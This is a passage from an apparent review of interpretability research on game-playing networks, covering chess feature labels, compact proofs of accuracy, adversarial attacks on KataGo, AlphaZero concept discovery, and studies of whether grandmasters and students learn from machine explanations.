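The simplest labels score best, and tactical ones, which would explain more about strong play, tend to score worse. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to features that are more specific than their labels. Some rules are also looser than the labels they test. For the player's own checkmates, the rule requires only that the queen or rook can give check, so a precision of 64.5% is weak evidence for the checkmate label.

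The list covers only about 20 of nearly half a million features, and Lin and colleagues chose which ones to include. Published examples often have this problem. If only 1% of a dictionary of 8,192 features made sense to people, researchers would still have about 80 good ones to show.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, partly avoided this by publishing features they had not hand-picked. They trained a sparse substitute for the feed-forward parts of two layers of Maia-3, a chess transformer, and annotated the first 20 features from each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. Of the 38 features with published annotations, they marked six (16%) as not interpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 30%. Some of the other annotations are rather loose, such as "either a rook in the corner or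 a center pawn movement option". Monroe and colleagues did not test the annotations with rules.

This result is encouraging, but Maia-3 learned to predict human players' moves, so it should contain more human concepts than a network trained to win. Monroe and colleagues also chose the two layers partly because layers in that part of the network had seemed the most interpretable. A few unlabelled features could account for much of the model's behaviour, so the share of features with a label doesn't measure the share of behaviour explained.

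### Proofs as a measure of explanation

Feature labels depend on human judgement, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, grade an explanation without human judgement or a reference algorithm. They turn the explanation into a mathematical proof that the network is correct on at least a certain share of inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

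The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation shows that a network always scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, ignoring some parts that nobody understands. If those parts can change any score by at most 2 points, the right answer still leads by at least 1, so we know the network is always correct without running it. If they can change a score by 3, the right answer could end up 1 point behind, so the proof can't guarantee that the network is always correct, even if it never makes a mistake.

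Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the largest number is 31 and the next is 30, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention. If the next is 28, the 31 gets about 98%.

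Without an explanation, the only way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy across the 151 networks for three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's attention and copying parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
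| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation is only approximately true of the network. Networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. We would expect this if the proofs measure how faithful an explanation is, although the relationship was fairly loose.

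Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method as a test for any explanation that describes a network's causal mechanism, whatever technique produced it. It has already helped with a disagreement between two teams that had published different accounts of small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as ways of reordering five objects. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either account. Their own, more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, with a proof that ran about three times faster than checking every input.

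The main obstacle to using this method on larger networks is that small errors add up. If 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of 1 point in a random direction, the total will typically be around 10, but a proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer networks. When they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel out in practice. They suggest, as one way forward, settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case.

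Chess also lacks a simple measure of accuracy for most positions. A proof about one-move checkmates is conceivable, because the rules determine whether a move gives checkmate, but the sparse substitutes for BT4 have far too much error for such a worst-case proof.

### Failures nobody predicted in Go

A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy can also hide a serious weakness if the failures are rare in the positions it covers but easy for an opponent to bring about. One example comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

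The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo acts as if the ring is safe until it is too late to save it. The strategy is simple enough that one of the researchers learned it and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups by training an opponent, not by studying how KataGo evaluates whether stones are safe. An explanation of that evaluation would have been very useful if it had covered ring-shaped groups, but one tested only on ordinary games could have seemed excellent and still missed the problem. Concept probes might not have helped either, because a probe can accurately detect that KataGo classifies a group as safe without showing whether the classification is correct.

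Later attempts to fix the problem suggest that nobody yet understands it well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo after its developers had trained it on positions with this kind of ring, and tried repeated rounds of training against new attackers. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of the same idea.

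To test whether KataGo's convolutional network explains its weakness to ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, and it lost to ring attacks too. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble following a ring all the way round. If that were the whole cause, a transformer should not have the weakness, because it can connect distant points directly.

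## Finding concepts that humans do not have

Some of a strong network's behaviour may be hard to explain because people lack the concepts for it. Probes find only concepts that someone has already named, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first, then tried to check that the concepts they found were new.

The study starts from a picture of two overlapping circles that Been Kim, one of its authors, had introduced earlier. Circle H contains what humans know, and circle M contains what the machine knows. King safety, a chess concept, is in the overlap. A machine-unique concept is in M but outside H. The study's example is from a 2016 game of Go, in which the program AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol.

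### What would make a concept new

A concept outside H could be a new element, meaning a property of positions that no existing idea captures, or a new combination of familiar ideas. It could also be a familiar idea with a new sense of when to apply it. AlphaZero's queen move to c1 looks like an example of this last kind. Every strong player knows about moving pieces to better squares, but few would do it while the enemy king is exposed.

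Schut and colleagues also count new connections between existing concepts as machine-unique. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. Chess books teach players to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety in the opening. AlphaZero learned without such rules, and it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. It is hard to prove that a connection of this kind is new, because players already have words for the concepts involved.

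Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like researchers who use probes, they assume that a direction in activation space can represent a concept.

### From a disagreement to a vector

AlphaZero always plays the same way from the same position, so Schut and colleagues started 1,308 games from different openings. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final version of AlphaZero and an earlier one preferred different moves. The earlier version was 75 Elo points weaker, so the final version would be expected to score about 61% against it. AlphaZero probably learned whatever explains these disagreements late in training, when it was already very strong.

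They then ran AlphaZero's search from each position and compared the line it chose with one it rejected. They used only rejected lines that had an estimated value at least 0.20 lower or that the search visited clearly less often, because the choice between two nearly equal lines might be arbitrary. They assumed that some concept explains the choice. The chosen line might increase the presence of that concept, as when a plan makes the pieces more active, or avoid it, as when a plan prevents the loss of a piece.

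The last step looks for a vector v that gives the chosen line a higher score at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, and T is 5 or 10. If the chosen line avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of v to zero, as the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes does. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and standard software can find it.

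The published inequality has a trivial solution in which every entry of v is zero, since both lines then always score 0. A working version has to exclude this solution, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 point more than the other. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the lines have two steps.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
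| 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, −1) |

For step 1 alone, the best vector is (0, 0.5), which scores the chosen line 2 and the rejected line 1. But at step 2 this vector gives the chosen line 0.5 and the rejected line 1, which is the wrong order. The best vector for both steps is (1, 0), which gives the chosen line 3 and the rejected line 2 at step 1, then 4 and 3 at step 2. It ignores the second activation, which was higher in the chosen line only at step 1. The vector (2, 0.5) also satisfies both conditions, but its entries add up to 2.5 instead of 1.

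The real problem has far more unknowns than conditions. Layer 19, where Schut and colleagues did much of their work, has 16,384 activations. If each activation independently had an even chance of being higher in the chosen line than in the rejected line at each of ten steps, about 16 would be higher at all ten steps by chance. A vector based on any one of these would satisfy all the conditions. Schut and colleagues reduced the risk of finding such vectors by adding more rejected lines that branch off at later moves, but they still expected many of their vectors to apply to only one position.

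### Checks on concepts that people already know

Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on concepts with human labels, measuring how often the conditions held on new examples. A random direction should put about half the pairs in the right order. In layer 19, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes such as knight outposts, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. The result for pieces is weak evidence, because the network's input already shows where they are. The Stockfish figure is an average of widely varying scores. Several concepts scored 100%, but a few, including one version of White's king safety, scored 0%, which is so far below chance that the optimisation itself probably failed for those concepts.

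The 92% is more relevant to the method's purpose, because the vectors for strategic themes also came from chosen and rejected lines. But AlphaZero chooses lines it rates highly, so a direction that tracked only how well the player was doing could satisfy the conditions for any theme. Testing each theme's vector on the other themes' puzzles would help rule this out.

The steering test has some bearing on this too. It used 14 strategic themes with 100 puzzles each, and changed the activations z to

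(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

where ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, α sets the strength of the change and β the size of the added vector. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles that matched the concept. Schut and colleagues chose β = 0.01, so the addition is tiny. With α = 0.5, for example, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as they were. Some of the improvement could therefore come from shrinking the activations. But vectors that had been more accurate on new examples produced larger gains, although the shrinking is the same for all of them, which suggests that the direction matters.

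Both tests used themes that people had already labelled. They support the method in general, but they don't show that AlphaZero uses any particular new concept.

### Teaching a student network

Schut and colleagues next discarded vectors that did not seem to contain useful, general knowledge. They tested each vector by checking whether another network could learn its concept from examples.

For each vector, they searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores the chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities and tested it on the rest.

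The training minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19, and it falls to 0 when they match. For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the final version's move probabilities.

In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students learned a concept much faster from its own prototypes than from random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. This also helps address the concern that a direction might only track who is doing well. Such a direction would fit almost any position, so its prototypes should teach no more than random positions do.

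However, students trained on prototypes also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes must therefore be better training material in general, perhaps because the right move is clearer in them. The students trained on prototypes improved most on prototypes of the concept they had studied, which is more specific evidence that they learned it.

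This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues report this figure together with the rule for choosing the student, and they don't give a minimum improvement a concept had to produce, so it is hard to know how many vectors failed because a student couldn't learn from their prototypes.

A concept that passes could still be one that humans already know. The published examples use a student from 16,000 iterations into training, and Kramnik thought that AlphaZero at about that stage had only a crude understanding of material. Such a student still has much to learn that any club player knows. It also has the same design as its teacher, so it might learn things from examples that a person could not.

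### Whether the concepts are new to humans

Schut and colleagues' evidence that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack comes from comparing its games with human games. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from each source and calculated the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. They informally treat this rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

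| Positions from | Rank of the input | Rank at layer 19 | Rank at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last one before the network divides into its policy and value heads, and layer 23 is in the policy head. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games need about 5% more directions than human games. The input ranks are almost the same, and slightly lower for AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues therefore argue that the extra directions do not come from a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games, for example because the games are longer.

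Equal input ranks don't fully answer that objection. Suppose one set of inputs contains the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another also contains (1, 1). Both sets have rank 2. If a layer adds a unit that is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the first set's rank stays at 2, because the new unit is always 0, while the second set's rank rises to 3. The extra direction comes from a combination that the first set lacks, and nobody would call "both" a new concept. AlphaZero's games could have a higher rank in layer 19 for the same reason, if they contain familiar features in unusual combinations.

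The novelty score applies a similar comparison to each vector. Schut and colleagues took the main directions in each set of activations and measured how well k of them could rebuild the vector:

novelty = (squared error using k directions from human games) − (squared error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

Suppose k = 1, the vector is (1, 2), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The best multiple of the human direction is (1, 0), which leaves an error of 2² = 4. The best multiple of AlphaZero's is (0, 2), which leaves an error of 1, so the novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, and the two filters together kept fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

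A positive score shows that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that people lack the concept. The threshold is low, because a vector that can be rebuilt almost perfectly from either set of games still passes if AlphaZero's set does slightly better. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may bias the comparison towards them. And people know many ideas that rarely appear in their games, sometimes because good opponents prevent them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty to humans is partly subjective, and offer the score as a more objective measure. It would be useful to test how many human-labelled concepts also pass, because if many did, the score would be measuring differences in style.

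Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose comparing a network with a list of known concepts instead of a set of games. They imagine a traveller who thinks the world is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise when the other falls, but diving into the ocean reduces both. The missing concept is depth, which makes the relations between the known concepts inconsistent. Two known concepts and an unknown one are "frustrated" if the sign of the relation between the known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations with the unknown one. Here the two distances have a negative relation with each other, but each also has a negative relation with depth, and the product of those two negatives is positive.

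Parisini and colleagues' measure was higher for a round world than for a flat one, as it should be, across 50 simulations of each (p = 0.005). The measure gave more weight to directions that affected the model's answer. An unweighted version did not distinguish the two worlds (p = 0.12).

For chess, the list could start with Stockfish's concepts. But a concept that people forgot to include would look the same as one that nobody has, and a new concept would go unnoticed if it caused no contradiction. In the simulations, the researchers deliberately left out depth, which they already knew about.

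### Saying what the examples have in common

Even if a vector represents a new concept, someone still has to say what the concept is. Schut and colleagues illustrate the problem with two positions that share a vector. In one, most players would develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so in one line White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. In the other position, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, which keeps a black knight out of e4 and prepares to push a pawn that shelters White's king.

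Schut and colleagues describe the concept their examples share as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, a description that could fit thousands of chess games. They concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the examples have in common, and that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to existing ideas. When they later tested the concepts on grandmasters, they avoided this problem by showing examples without labels.

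A vector may also not represent a single concept, and the student test doesn't rule this out. If a vector mixed three unrelated ideas, a random split would put examples of all three in both the training and test positions, and the student would still improve.

Schut and colleagues tried to clarify the meaning of each vector by linking it to others that tend to be present in the same positions. The vector behind the bishop and queen moves is strongly linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces. When they trained students on two concepts, the students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But the resulting graph has 791 concepts and 29% of all possible links, so the average concept is linked to about 228 others. The method also describes new concepts through their relations to old ones, which helps least with whatever is new.

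### Coining new words

One possible response is to create new words for machine concepts instead of translating them into existing ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need such words, just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to discuss each other's play efficiently. A good word has a useful level of detail: a word for the exact position of every chair in a room would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys very little.

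New words could also help prevent wishful thinking. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. The advice also suits chess, where a label like "king safety" can hide differences between AlphaZero's concept and Stockfish's.

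Researchers have added words to a language model by training only the list of numbers that represents each new word. They used two of the words to teach the model human concepts, the length and diversity of responses. Another word stood for the model's own notion of a good response.

One objection to coining new words is that people can combine existing ones into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people could describe a house every time, but they would have trouble forming words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But Hewitt and colleagues concede much of the stronger claim in their title, because if a long description is enough to understand a concept, so is the existing vocabulary.

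They also say that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. Schut and colleagues could easily call one of AlphaZero's vectors "concept 37", but they would know no more about what its prototypes share. AlphaZero also doesn't take words as input, so researchers couldn't use a new word to query it.

Language models can try to define the new words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a 2025 follow-up, asked models open-ended questions about words they had learned. One word had been trained to make a model give incorrect answers, and the model's description of it mentioned incorrect answers. Not every question produced a useful description. The researchers could recognise the good descriptions because they had chosen the concept themselves. They could not check descriptions this way for a concept that nobody has, and the model would also have to define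 that concept in existing words.

### Concepts that may have no description

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and says that work on concepts without one "remains underexplored". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) want to make such concepts a field of study. They call a representation in a language model a xeno-representation if the model uses it and no adequate human concept exists for it.

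This standard is stricter than Kim's. A mermaid is a new combination of familiar parts, so it would not count even if it were surprising. Most of what Schut and colleagues describe would not count either, if AlphaZero is combining known ideas or using them at unexpected times.

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that such representations could exist. Any subset of a network's internal states counts as a property, so N states have 2ᴺ possible properties. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Only a tiny fraction of these could have short descriptions. But this is true of any system with ten switches, and nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that the system never uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical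 question.

They also ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts if there is so much room for unfamiliar ones, and answer that the methods favour familiar concepts. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers judge it partly by whether people can label the results. This criticism is fair, and it explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, but it gives little reason to think they exist.

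To find a concept that humans do not have, Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal structure that researchers can locate repeatedly, that affects the model's behaviour when they change it, and that existing methods can't describe well. The last condition is the difficult one, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. The networks that learned modular multiplication might have seemed good candidates before someone tried the right Fourier transform.

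Pierucci and colleagues do not report finding a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. One example, a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, doesn't fit their definition, since they say people could describe it completely.

Identifying a representation and interpreting it are separate tasks. Researchers can locate, measure and change a direction in a network's activations while disagreeing about what it means, or having no idea. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to test whether a person has grasped such a concept without having to describe it. The person studies examples, perhaps with quizzes from the model, and then predicts whether the concept is present in new positions. These predictions are checked against the network's activations. Someone who predicts well has learned to recognise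 whatever the direction picks out, even if nobody can put it into words.

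## Whether people can learn what the model knows

Someone who can recognise a concept may still be unable to use it. A stricter standard is transfer, which requires people to do better on new cases after studying an explanation. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a version of this standard in 1988. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Michie called an AI system weak if its predictions improve with more data, strong if it also provides hypotheses and explanations, and ultra-strong if it can teach a hypothesis to a person. The textbook rates AlphaGo as weak.

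Later researchers turned Michie's idea into a measurement. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, compare two random groups of people. One group studies examples without help, while the other studies what the machine provides. Both then answer new questions without their study material. The effect of the explanation is

E = (average score with the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying examples alone)

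Suppose both groups would have scored 40% at the start, and afterwards the group with explanations scores 70% and the group without them scores 60%. E is then 10 percentage points. Comparing only the first group's scores before and after would put the explanation's effect at 30 points, but people gain 20 of those just from studying examples.

E can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) used rules that a machine had learned for simple two-person games. People given rules within certain limits of complexity did significantly better than people who learned alone, but rules outside those limits made people do significantly worse.

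In the 2025 trial, participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54. Participants then solved 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. Explanations written by language models gave them no advantage over studying alone, even though other language models had rated those explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies. Short explanations by experts helped only participants who had started with better scores. Ai and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

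The machines in these studies had learned short logic programs, so the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to teach. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero that nobody could state.

### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters took part. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues report that one had an Elo rating between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had analysed AlphaZero's games for the earlier study of its chess knowledge, so at least one participant knew its style well.

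Each player worked on three or four of the concepts that passed the filters for teachability and novelty, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, the players chose a move in each puzzle. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. Phase 3 tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. In both phases 1 and 3, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between these two phases at random and never gave the players labels for the concepts.

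| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

The published paper gives the fourth player's change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for 8, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12.

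Matching AlphaZero's move is a rather coarse measure of learning. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues say players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their phase 3 comments but then chose another, which counted as a failure. A player could also get full credit without seeing the whole plan. In one phase 1 puzzle, a grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4 but later said that AlphaZero's follow-up, a quiet queen move to g2, "didn't occur to me".

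### A rough check of the statistics

Schut and colleagues don't publish a pooled score or the change for each concept, but the players' results add up to 13 of 52 puzzles solved (25%) in phase 1 and 24 of 51 (47%) in phase 3. The player who solved none in phase 1 accounted for nearly half of the 11 additional solutions. If every answer were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because answers from the same player or about the same concept are likely to be related.

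The reported standard error looks too small. Each concept's score can change only by a whole number of puzzles, and the 13 changes have to add up to 11. Eight scores rose, three stayed the same and two fell, so the changes vary least if five scores rose by 2, three rose by 1 and two fell by 1. Even then, the standard deviation is 1.14 puzzles, and dividing it by the square root of 13 gives a standard error of 0.32. Every other combination that fits the published figures gives a larger standard error.

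If the reported 0.12 is meant to be the ordinary standard error across concepts, it should be at least 0.32, though it may be some other quantity. With a standard error of at least 0.32, the average improvement is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7, and the 95% interval is at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. A cruder test counts only whether scores rose or fell, not by how much. If each of the 10 scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

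The players probably improved, but the data give little indication of how much. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions.

### Other reasons for the improvement

The puzzles were divided at random, so those in phase 3 could be easier only by chance, and the standard error across concepts already reflects such chance differences. Priming is harder to dismiss. In phase 2, the players saw a series of positions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move, so they may have learned to distrust natural moves in general. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level should be less susceptible because they routinely look for surprising ideas. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

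The players could also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its tendency to give up material for space. They would then have learned something from AlphaZero, but not the particular concepts the vectors were supposed to represent. Priming and learning the general style would both tend to raise scores on every concept, so a smaller standard error would not rule out either.

The student networks learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions, even when the test positions were random. The human study had no group that trained on random positions, so the grandmasters' gains could have been just as general.

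### Concepts or calculation

The Lichess post suggests another explanation: grandmasters often know the relevant idea but don't calculate well enough to see that it works. Its example is the puzzle in which AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 before retreating it to e3, while the grandmaster moved it straight to e3. Either way, the bishop ends up on e3 with Black to move, so the detour's only effect is to put Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7.

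In the line with the queen sacrifice, Black castles and the players exchange knights on d4, where Black recaptures with a pawn and White's queen takes it. Black's other knight moves from f6 to g4, opening the diagonal from the bishop on g7 to the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up a queen and a knight, worth 12 points by the usual piece values, for two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10. White still stands better, but only because the pawn is on h6.

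Provoking a weak pawn is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. To choose the bishop move because of this line, a player would have to foresee the queen sacrifice and correctly judge the position after it. There is also a simpler reason for the move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, play the other knight to h5 and then advance a pawn to f5. This plan is less effective when Black has a pawn on h6. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave this reason and added that White could use the h6 pawn as a target for a kingside advance.

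Calculation may explain why the players failed in phase 1, but it is a poor explanation for why they improved, because studying a dozen puzzles is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better. The puzzles could change which moves the player calculates, either because the player has learned the concept or because of priming. The grandmaster who missed the bishop move went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on that concept.

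The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn: playing for space while behind in material. In phase 3, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to c5, where AlphaZero rates the rook as misplaced. Schut and colleagues attribute this disagreement about the resulting position to AlphaZero's priorities, but the grandmaster might also have changed their mind after calculating further.

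### The missing control experiment

To separate the concepts from these other influences, half the players could study concept A and the other half concept B, with everyone taking tests on both before and after. Priming, practice and a feeling for AlphaZero's style should raise scores on both concepts, so the effect of studying a particular concept is

(gain on the concept studied) − (gain on the other concept)

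Suppose the players go from solving 3 of 12 puzzles to 6 on the concept they studied, and from 3 to 5 on the one they didn't study. Then only one of the three extra puzzles is due to studying the concept. The two concepts should have little in common, because otherwise learning one might help with the other.

Several additions would make the result easier to interpret. Half the players could take the two sets of test puzzles in the opposite order, to cancel out differences in difficulty. The tests could include positions where the natural move is best, so that a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would lose points. Another group could study the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lines, to provide the self-study baseline in Ai and colleagues' formula. A separate engine could score each move for quality, so that players would not lose points for an equally good alternative.

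Such an experiment would need many more players. Suppose half of the observed improvement is specific to the concept, so players solve 47% of the puzzles for the concept they studied and 36% of those for the other. A simple comparison would need about 310 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 26 players giving 12 answers of each kind. Few people play as well as the four in the original study, and Schut and colleagues suspect that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

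### Explanations with no content

A control group that receives no explanation may not be enough, because people can respond to the mere presence of one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* with online workers who knew the rules of chess. Each worker had up to 10 practice puzzles about forks and pins, then up to 5 test puzzles without help. After a mistake in practice, every worker saw the recommended move. One group saw only the move, while a second also received a placebo explanation that added nothing to the recommendation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third group received a useful explanation, for example that the move forks the king and rook.

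The score rewarded speed as well as accuracy:

score = 1 / √(number of moves tried × seconds taken)

The average test scores were 0.110 with no explanation, 0.102 with a placebo and 0.129 with a useful explanation. For someone who made the two required moves without a mistake, these scores correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds. Useful explanations were significantly better than placebos (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than no explanation. During practice, the placebo group scored highest, at 0.130, and significantly better than the group without explanations, but it lost this advantage on the test, when the help was no longer available.

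These results are somewhat fragile. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took too long or contained too many mistakes. They removed a similar share from each group, so this probably did not favour any one group. But they compared puzzle attempts instead of people, and attempts by the same person are not independent. Reading the explanations also interrupted the practice puzzles, which could have put the two explanation groups at a disadvantage on those puzzles.

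The groups of workers did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the agent had explained, so their opinions did not show which explanations were useful. With only about 30 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, so it does not prove that placebos are equally satisfying. It is still a reason to be cautious about the grandmasters' comments. They may well have been right to call AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but such praise is weak evidence that they could use the ideas themselves.

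### Strategies in words

The grandmasters learned from examples without a description of what they had in common. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether written descriptions help. They gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved 10 puzzles with no text, 10 with the book's solution and 10 with a description by OpenAI's o3, a language model given Stockfish's best lines. They rotated the conditions so that each puzzle appeared equally often in all three.

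Stockfish rated the position each student reached, and a formula converted this rating to an estimated chance of winning. Being one pawn ahead gives about 0.59. The researchers scored the students in two ways. In the simpler score, the opponent always makes the best reply. In the stricter one, the opponent makes whichever of its three best replies the student handles worst.

| Opponent's replies | No text | Text from the book | Text by o3 | Best possible |
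|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Worst-handled of three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

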